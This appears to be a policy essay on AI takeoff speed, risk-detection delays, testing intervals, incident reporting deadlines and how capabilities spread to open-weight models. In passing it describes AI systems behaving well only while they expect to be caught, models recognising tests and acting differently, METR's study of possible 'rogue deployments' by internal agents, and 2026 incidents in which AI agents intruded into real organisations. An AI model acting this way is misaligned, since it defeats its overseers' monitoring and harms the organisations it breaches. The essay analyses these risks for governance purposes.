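| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 to 62.5 metres |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | About five times the weight of any earlier ship |
| Two transatlantic telegraph cables, 1858 and 1866 | Time to send a short message | More than a week by ship to hours or less |
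| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude | About 1 to 25 miles |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About four times the fastest liner |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Nearly doubled |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight, relative to TNT | About 2 to 4,500 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York | About 14 hours to 24 minutes |
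| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | About 30 to over 90 kelvin |

The circumstances varied. Nuclear weapons drew on newly discovered physics and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices. The *Great Eastern* seems to have been built mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel wanted to build it, and it lost money for years. The transatlantic flight resulted from steady progress. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the ocean until their range reached about 1,600 miles. By then, they were already far faster than ships.

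By Grace's quick count, 15 of the trends also had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. If that relationship is real, people who see a jump should expect fast progress to follow, which would leave them less time than the jump alone would suggest.

Twelve of the 38 trends had a large, robust jump. That share is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had a jump equal to even ten years' worth of progress.

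This is less reassuring than it seems, because ten years is a long time in AI. If time horizons double every 131 days, a ten-year jump would be about 28 doublings, or a more than 200-million-fold increase. In the power-station example, a jump worth 14 months of progress would use up the whole lead time, but AI Impacts wouldn't have counted it. Grace describes chess as strikingly smooth even though one program was four years ahead of the trend in 2008.

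### How smooth progress can have abrupt effects

Suppose an AI model can complete an attack only if it gets 20 steps right in a row. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the attack in 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds in 82% of attempts. The next table shows the effect of repeatedly halving the error rate.

| Errors per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|
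| 20% | 1% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 2.5% | 60% |
| 1.25% | 78% |

Testers who ran the first model ten times would have an 89% chance of seeing no successes. After the error rate per step halves three times, the model succeeds more often than it fails. The testers could have noticed the trend earlier by scoring each step separately. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that one error ruins the attempt, so an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes would do better. The later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, which on the same assumptions implies that it got each step right about 98.4% of the time. A model that got each step right 90% of the time would have finished about one attempt in 30.

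Developers also release models as separate versions, so outsiders see progress in jumps even if the underlying research advances smoothly. If the developer in the power-station example releases one model in month 12 and the next in month 24, the first scores 4 points and the second 16. Testers who can examine only released models find the ability at a quarter of the dangerous level, learn nothing new for a year, and then find that it has reached that level. More frequent releases would make the jumps smaller without slowing the trend.

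A contest between attackers and defenders can also change suddenly. Suppose attackers need 60 days to turn a newly announced software flaw into a working attack, and defenders need 30 days to install the repair. AI halves the attackers' time every eight months, while the defenders get no faster. For the first eight months, repairs arrive in time and the attackers' progress does no visible harm. By month 16, the attackers need only 15 days, so systems are exposed for 15 days before the repair is installed. If the defenders use AI to install repairs faster, the attackers overtake them later or not at all.

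Yudkowsky describes a similar threshold inside the AI itself. A system has a reason to behave well if it expects its operators to catch it misbehaving, but loses that reason once it is certain it can hide. A small improvement in its ability to hide could therefore cause a large change in behaviour, and the good behaviour of weaker models would be poor evidence about stronger ones. He offers this as a possibility, to show that smooth technical progress needn't have smooth consequences.

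Watching the right quantity can make some abrupt effects predictable. Grace points out that anyone comparing the trends for rockets and aeroplanes in the 1950s could have foreseen the missile jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, and a ballistic missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean. The equivalent for AI would be to track the success rate per step, or how much time attackers need compared with defenders.

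### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have debated whether language models themselves show such jumps. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On some tests, including arithmetic, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply.

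In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If a sum has a five-digit answer, a model gets no credit unless all five digits are right, just as the 20-step attack fails unless every step succeeds. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the same models improved smoothly.

That explanation accounts for much of the original evidence, but probably not all of it. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models improved on some tasks only after their general prediction error in training fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

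The explanation also doesn't solve the practical problem. An attacker who gets 19 of 20 steps right may achieve nothing, so all-or-nothing scoring may be the right way to measure the danger. Partial credit can show that the danger is approaching, but testers still need to know which smaller abilities to score and how they combine.

### Whether a slower takeoff is better

A slow takeoff is useful only if people use the extra time. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare takeoffs that last days, weeks or months with ones that last years or decades. They think slow takeoffs are more likely to end well, for three reasons.

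Safety researchers now have to guess what form advanced AI will take, so some of their work may prove useless. In a slow takeoff, they would have time to study something close to the real system, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread beyond specialists, perhaps producing hundreds of times as much safety work. Competitors would have time to catch up, so several groups would probably have advanced AI. That would keep the balance of power closer to today's and make the outcome less dependent on any one system behaving well.

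The last effect is also the source of their main reservation, because they aren't sure that a world with several such powers is good overall. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay adds that competition could lead to arms races and conflict, whereas a quick monopoly might avoid them but represent fewer people's interests. Competition could also lengthen response time, since a safeguard that one developer could adopt in a month might take years if ten developers in several countries have to agree to it.

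Slowing AI progress can also conflict with making AI easy to understand and control. Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider AI modelled closely on the human brain, which they think would be harder to understand and control than a system with a clear internal structure. For the same reason, it might be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They suggest the slower path might be worth the loss of clarity. The commenter thinks such AI might be safer in any case, because people understand how humans behave.

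The essay advises technical researchers to prepare mainly for a fast takeoff, because few others would have time to help and each contribution would count for more. It advises people who can influence strategy to try to make a slow takeoff more likely rather than assume a fast one. The commenter thinks fast takeoffs are too improbable to deserve most of the technical effort. The case for a slow takeoff, though, rests heavily on the expectation that people will see the danger and act.

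### Changes too small to cause alarm

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people might lose influence without losing control of an AI system in a single dramatic event. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to take part. As AI does more of the work, companies and governments need people less, and those that insist on keeping humans involved may lose out to competitors that don't. Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it, even as people as a whole lose influence.

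When progress is gradual, there may be no clear moment at which detection should happen. Suppose a government transfers another 2% of its decisions to AI every month. An alarm that sounds when AI's share changes by more than 5 percentage points in a month would never sound, even though AI would make half of the decisions by month 25. An alarm set at a total share of 30% would sound in month 15, but somebody has to choose that level in advance, and people used to 29% may see no reason to stop at 30%.

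Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios leave out resistance, even though societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but, according to Jedlička, none that holds it back. He also expects people to react to what they think AI will do, much as a rumour can make depositors withdraw their money and ruin a sound bank. Serious social conflict could therefore begin before AI can do what people fear.

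This is a fair objection to calling the slide inevitable, but it doesn't show that resistance would come in time or address the right problem. Jedlička uses his historical parallels to illustrate recurring patterns and doesn't claim that AI will repeat them. In one of them, governments put more money into sciences with military uses after the Manhattan Project succeeded, which suggests the opposite of restraint.

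Others reply that people may lose their jobs but keep their influence, because they could own shares in AI companies or tax them through the state. That works only if governments still answer to voters once they no longer depend on their labour. In a forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter who considers the problem worth working on wanted more concrete scenarios and more evidence for the empirical claims. Without them, it is hard to say which measurements would reveal the problem early.

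### Whether a limited disaster would prompt action

A frightening but recoverable disaster might prompt a response that gradual change does not. Christiano expected very powerful AI to arrive in a world where strange things were already happening and "probably everyone is already freaking out". Yudkowsky doubted that such a warning would come, and that governments would respond sensibly if it did.

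Warning events have sometimes changed policy quickly. In the autumn of 1937, a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans because its maker had dissolved the drug in a poison. In June 1938, the United States passed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The cause was obvious, the victims were sympathetic, and a bill to reform drug regulation had been before Congress since 1933.

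Other warnings were largely ignored. In 1993, a truck bomb at the World Trade Center in New York killed six people, but it led to far smaller changes than the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which Congress created a federal agency for transport security within ten weeks. Yudkowsky uses the 2001 attacks to argue that the response to a smaller event, even one that comes first, may differ from the response to a larger one by far more than the events differ in scale.

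A warning can also be ambiguous. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, American regulators issued new instructions to pilots but let other 737 MAXs keep flying. They grounded them in March 2019, after a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing another 157. AI incidents may be at least as hard to interpret, because a developer can describe the same event as a dangerous tendency in the model or as a mistake in a test. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked real organisations are ambiguous in this way.

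Covid-19 supports both sides. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that regulators were still moving at their leisurely pace and that rich countries weren't rushing to build more vaccine factories. But companies had developed, tested and begun to distribute vaccines within a year of the outbreak, far faster than usual. An obvious emergency made people act, though they didn't always take the measures that would have helped most.

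Stopping one project can also be much faster than making a rule for everyone. In He Jiankui's case, stopping the project took days, while making the rule took 27 months. An AI time horizon that doubled every 131 days would grow nearly eightyfold in 27 months.

Even a warning that everyone understands has to come early enough for governments to act. If AI first causes a limited disaster when it has a quarter of the ability needed to cause a severe one, its ability has to double only twice more. At 131 days per doubling, that takes less than nine months. The president signed the 1938 drug law about eight months after the deaths, but Congress had already spent more than four years on the bill.

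## How long it takes to detect a risk

In the power-station example, the first signs of the dangerous ability exist for 10 months before anyone who could act learns of them. With a real frontier model, the detection delay runs through several steps:

1. Training ends. The model may already have the ability, but nobody has looked for it.
2. The developer's staff begin to use the model in their own work.
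3. Testers examine what it can do.
4. Someone decides what the results mean.
5. The developer tells people outside the company.

Use and testing often overlap. The delay also ends at different times for different people. A developer can add a safeguard after step 4, but a legislator usually has to wait for step 5.

### Inside the company

Developers can keep a model to themselves for months. When METR published its November study of Anthropic, three of the company's models were still unreleased. The Indian Express reports that training had ended in July for Model 2, in August or September for Model 3, and in September or October for Model 4. Model 2 had therefore been trained but unreleased for three to four months. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that outside observers and policymakers find it hard to judge the rate of progress because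 most research happens inside the leading companies.

Internal use can reveal failures that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited use by staff, it failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. Customers never used that version, but it was already acting inside the company when staff found the problem.

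Staff can't watch everything AI agents do. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions that month. An automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 21,000. A second system, which reviews the agents' work afterwards, sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. Human reviewers therefore depend heavily on software to choose what they see.

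A fault in a safeguard can also go unnoticed. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. In August 2026, it disclosed an eleven-month gap in these classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An ability that doubles every four months would grow almost sevenfold in that time.

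### Deciding what the results mean

Test results rarely settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Each condition in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, calls for judgement. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed. For the second condition, progress has to be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly have caused a substantial part of the increase.

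The company's statements changed considerably during 2026:

| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Claude Opus 4.6 has not crossed the threshold then in force, but ruling this out is getting harder and more subjective |
| 26 October | Anthropic may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | This has already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
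| 9 November | The newly released Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic has met it, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models |

The February statement comes from Anthropic (2026), a page of updates to the policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the later statements through the company's stock-market filings and the technical document for Mythos 5.2.

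If Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, which METR considers plausible, almost four months passed before the company declared it. But according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then. Researchers can't measure how long it takes to detect a crossing if they disagree about when it happened.

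Detection is slow partly because much of the evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", according to the filing. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research that produced it is over. Anthropic's policy allows for this by counting a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes. That can lead to an earlier decision, but it leaves outsiders with less to check. The filing doesn't name the future models or give dates.

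### Testing at intervals

Even a perfect test finds an ability only when somebody runs it. Suppose a developer tests its models every 6 months and takes 1 month to analyse and report the results. In the worst case, an ability reaches the level that would set off an alarm on the day after a test. Decision-makers then hear about it 7 months later. In the meantime, it has grown by a factor of

2^((interval + reporting time) ÷ doubling time)

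If the ability doubles every 4 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, in 7 months. The developer therefore needs a safety margin of 3.4 and has to set the alarm level at about 30% of the dangerous level. An ability that reaches the alarm level halfway between two tests goes unreported for 4 months and doubles once in that time.

The next table gives the margin for other intervals, assuming 1 month for reporting in every case. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months for cyber tasks. A doubling time of 2 months would mean software progress was about twice as fast as it is now.

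| Time between tests | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.4 | 11 |
| 12 months | 3.1 | 9.5 | 91 |

Halving the doubling time squares the margin, so an alarm level chosen when progress was slower can become badly wrong. These margins also ensure only that the developer learns of the danger before it arrives. If a safeguard takes another 3 months to install, the margin of 3.4 rises to 2^(10/4), or 5.7.

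Anthropic found it difficult to work with an explicit margin. Its first policy, from 2023, required tests every three months and a sixfold buffer in the scale of training. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its latest tests had finished three days late, and that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the buffer. With its methods, the company couldn't confidently predict how much ability a given increase in scale would add, so it had relied on experience and rough estimates. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

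Anthropic also extended the interval between tests to six months, to avoid rushed, poor-quality tests. With a doubling time of 4 months and 1 month for reporting, that change raises the necessary margin from a factor of 2 to a factor of 3.4. It could still be the right choice if the slower tests find abilities that quicker ones would have missed.

### What prompts an assessment

The main developers' safety frameworks now rely on different triggers.

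| Developer | Regular schedule | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report every 3 to 6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model; a decision that an internal model is significantly riskier than those already analysed |
| OpenAI | No fixed interval | Each release of a frontier model |
| Google DeepMind | "Regularly", with no fixed interval | Signs of an exceptional increase in a model's abilities |

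Anthropic's risk reports describe the company's models as they stood on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. A model that staff start using the day after one coverage date may therefore not appear in a report for 7 months, the same delay as in the worked example. The August 2026 report used the full 30 days: it was published on 14 August and covered models as of 15 July. thezvi comments that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

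Anthropic has promised a separate analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks, but it has no deadline for making that determination. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic itself decides which internal models meet the condition for inclusion in its reports.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group reviews the reports on a model's abilities and safeguards and advises the company's leaders on whether to deploy it, and OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier model release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The second requirement can work only if OpenAI tests models during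 development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

Google DeepMind aimed in its first framework, from May 2024, to test models at every sixfold increase in effective computing power (which also counts better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning. In February 2025, the company dropped both figures but kept its early-warning tests. The alert level for these tests should be low enough to show that a model may reach a threshold before the next round. The framework lets the company widen this safety margin or test more often if progress speeds up.

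### Why a test can miss a danger

When models score close to the maximum on a test, the test is saturated and can no longer rule out much risk. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of whether models can work autonomously were saturated by the time of the February 2026 risk report. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members instead. By August, its best task-based tests of research ability were saturated too. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with noticeably less conviction, according to rud.is.

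Testers can also put too little effort into drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts, a single test will probably fail, but a patient attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

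Some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limit of its assessment that this may be more common than the company believes.

Some of a model's abilities become known only after customers have it. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that new capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The company says it might then have to withdraw or retrain the model.

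### What outside reviewers can establish

The broadest outside assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited text of the models' step-by-step reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

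METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. Nobody could have reached that conclusion about unreleased models from public evidence alone.

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and METR published it on 19 May, 64 days after the period ended. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If the second assessment ends eight months after the first and takes two months to publish, an ability that doubles every four months can grow 5.7-fold in the ten months between the end of the first assessment and the second report.

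METR's access depended on the companies' consent. Any company could have withdrawn before approving the release of its non-public information, and METR would not have disclosed the withdrawal publicly. Participants could remove or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. METR did not need the companies' approval for the final report, and it considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

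METR's 8 May review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how much outsiders may have to rely on later events to assess a risk. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but METR found the evidence inadequate. Besides the weaknesses of the staff survey, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

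It eventually agreed because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for about three months. METR had tested the model, and nobody had reported that it had automated research in any important field. This kind of reassurance isn't available for a model the public can't use, and it comes too late to inform the decision to release a model.

Reviews can be faster when the question is narrower. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 on 12 March, 29 days after the report's date. Under its current policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a risk report. Such a review is compulsory if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, can also require a review of any risk report, though that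 review may be private. It is unclear whether the next report will count as covering a model that has crossed the threshold, because the November determination rests partly on models that don't exist yet or that Anthropic hasn't named.

### The delays in the 2026 incidents

Several intrusions by AI agents in 2026 make it possible to date when dangerous behaviour was detected. The last column gives the time since the first day of each event.

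| Incident | Event | Who learned what | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face told the public of the intrusion on 16 July | 5 days |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible | 9 days |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports on 26 August | 46 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | The government learned of the incident on 10 September | 84 days |
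| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic told the public on 30 July | At least 3 months for the earliest |

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates of the attack, and METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. In response, OpenAI paused some training. It also isolated its research systems more strictly and tightened their network access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

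Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly. Code from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Organisations breached this way stay exposed until someone tells them, because they don't know to look for damage or change their passwords.

The government learned of the Medicare incident 12 weeks after it happened, which is long enough for an AI ability that doubles every 4 months to grow by about 60%. The table probably understates the usual delay, because it can include only incidents that somebody has discovered and disclosed.

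### Reporting deadlines

Several governments now set time limits for the last step of reporting to the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines in days. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its safety practices align with the Californian law and the European code.

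| Rules | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm to people, property or the environment | 15 days |

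The reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident or its model's part in it. A five-day limit would not have shortened the nine days that OpenAI took to identify its own agents, and a developer that rarely checks its records can report an incident later than one that checks them every day.

California's law mainly covers death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer to escape its controls in a way that materially raises such a risk, so an intrusion that injures nobody may fall outside it. Discovering a dangerous ability without any incident doesn't start any of the periods in the table. California partly fills that gap by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

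### The evidence dilemma

An official who receives an early warning still has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 30 countries, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared and make some measures impossible.

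Waiting for a second test can use up the whole safety margin. Suppose a developer tests every 6 months, reports after 1 month, and sets its alarm at 30% of the dangerous level. A test catches the ability just as it reaches the alarm level, which is the best possible timing. Officials suspect the result is a fluke and ask for confirmation from the next round. By the time that report arrives, 7 months after the first test, the ability has grown to 3.4 times its earlier level and is at the dangerous level. Repeating the test immediately would take far less time, though it might repeat the same mistake.

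Developers can sometimes act before the evidence is conclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. It could do this because it had prepared the safeguards in advance and could relax them if they proved unnecessary. A law is harder to reverse, and strong evidence of harms from embryo editing that appear in middle age could take decades to emerge.

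Evidence can become outdated while experts are still collecting it. The first International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October, the report's leaders had decided an annual report was too slow and published an interim update. Between January and August, the time horizon of the best models roughly tripled.

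## How long before a capability spreads beyond its developer

In the power-station example, the law takes effect in month 28, four months after the developer's models become able to black out a region. Those four months are less dangerous if nobody outside the company can use the models for an attack. Suppose other developers need six months to catch up, and one of them then publishes a model that anyone can download. Criminals get the ability in month 30, two months after the law takes effect. If catching up takes only three months, they get it in month 27, a month before the law takes effect.

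In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming available to almost anyone. Toner suggests that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, and that researchers can lengthen it by forecasting a dangerous capability before any model has it, so that preparation starts earlier. Late detection leaves less time to prepare. If outsiders learn of the capability two months into a six-month buffer, they have four months left.

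### Falling costs and open release

Few companies can afford to reach a new capability first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use a simple model to explain why others follow:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on computing power, f_h converts money into calculations, and f_a converts calculations into the performance p of the trained model. Both functions rise over time as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, so more people can reach it (the "access effect"). The same budget also buys better performance (the "performance effect"), so the biggest spenders usually have new capabilities by the time others can copy their old ones.

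According to the paper's figures, the number of calculations a dollar buys doubled about every 24 months between 2006 and 2021, and better algorithms halved the calculations needed for one image-recognition test every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these trends halve the cost of the same performance roughly every 6.5 months. Actual prices fell at a similar rate. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a halving every 6.3 months. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a halving every 7.2 months.

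If the cost of training halves every 6.5 months, a run that costs $100 million, as GPT-4's reportedly did, would cost $1 million after about three and a half years. The estimates of this rate are old and come mostly from image recognition, but they suggest that falling costs alone would take years to spread a capability beyond its developer.

Capabilities spread sooner than most people could afford to train a comparable model, because they don't have to train one themselves. Some well-funded developers publish models that cost far more to train than an individual could spend. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and users can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Competitors can imitate a leading model by training on its answers, employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and thieves can copy a model's weights. Meta's Llama appeared on the public internet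 a week after the company offered it to researchers on request, as Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024).

Toner concludes that governments can't keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of reach indefinitely. The best models will still need huge computing clusters that governments can watch, but each year more people can afford the capabilities of last year's best models. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land comes under scrutiny. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even real nuclear controls, which benefit from the scarcity of enriched uranium, have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

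### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. AISI reports its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists further results.

| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
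|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on separate cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro on separate cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on simulated attacks on whole networks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on an index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Understanding photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |

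Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates a longer lag of 6 to 12 months for Chinese models. The leading open-weight models, including GLM and DeepSeek, are Chinese, so his estimate and the measured lags apply to mostly the same models.

Some of the difference comes from the tests. Epoch's 4 months is an average over many kinds of benchmark, whereas AISI tests only cyber skills. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on AISI's 70 separate tasks than on long attacks. In the 32-step attack, it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares public and private tests, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, which would turn Epoch's 4 months into nearly 8,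 within Amodei's range. The post adds that private testers often run open-weight models through outside services, which may make the models look worse than they are.

All these lags measure how long past abilities took to spread, but defenders need to know when *today's* best abilities will be widely available. Epoch puts the average gap at 8 points on its capabilities index. If open-weight models gain 14 points a year, as the frontier has done since late 2024, they will make up those 8 points in about 7 months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, matching GPT-5.4 only 3.4 months after that model's release, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

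A sudden advance at the frontier can lengthen the wait further. On AISI's tests, the lag was 4 to 7 months in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months in most of 2025, but AISI warns against using this to predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the institute and its American counterpart, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed significantly worse than the newest frontier models on cyber tests.

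The lags are also measured only from a closed model's release, when the company may already have had the capability for months, as with the unreleased Anthropic models that METR studied. Those months add time to prepare, but outsiders can use it only if the company tells them about the capability.

An open-weight model that catches up is often cheaper to use as well. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that the cost per task fell 45-fold, from $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 to $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later. Between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, it fell only 2.5-fold, from $15.17 to $6.12. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and other services may charge different amounts. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. Someone who runs such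 a model at home doesn't depend on a provider that might notice an attack and cut off access.

### What defenders can do with the time

Bernardi and colleagues recommend preparing society for capabilities that will spread anyway, and sort the measures by where they interrupt the path to harm. For the power station, international agreements to prosecute attackers could discourage an attempt ("avoidance"). AI tools that detect intruders could make the attempt fail ("defence"). If the attack succeeded, spare equipment and a plan for rapid repairs would shorten the blackout ("remedy"). *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes ways to measure how well prepared a society is.

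Some preparations take much longer than others. Toner's examples for biological attacks include stockpiling protective equipment, which a government could begin within months, and developing a universal flu vaccine, which would take much longer. Pilz and colleagues add that a better model may not help defenders much in biology, because a cure can be harder to find than a poison. Defenders have better prospects in software, since whoever has the best model can look for flaws before anyone with a weaker model can exploit them.

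In April 2026, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. OpenAI also limited the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra when it released the model in September.

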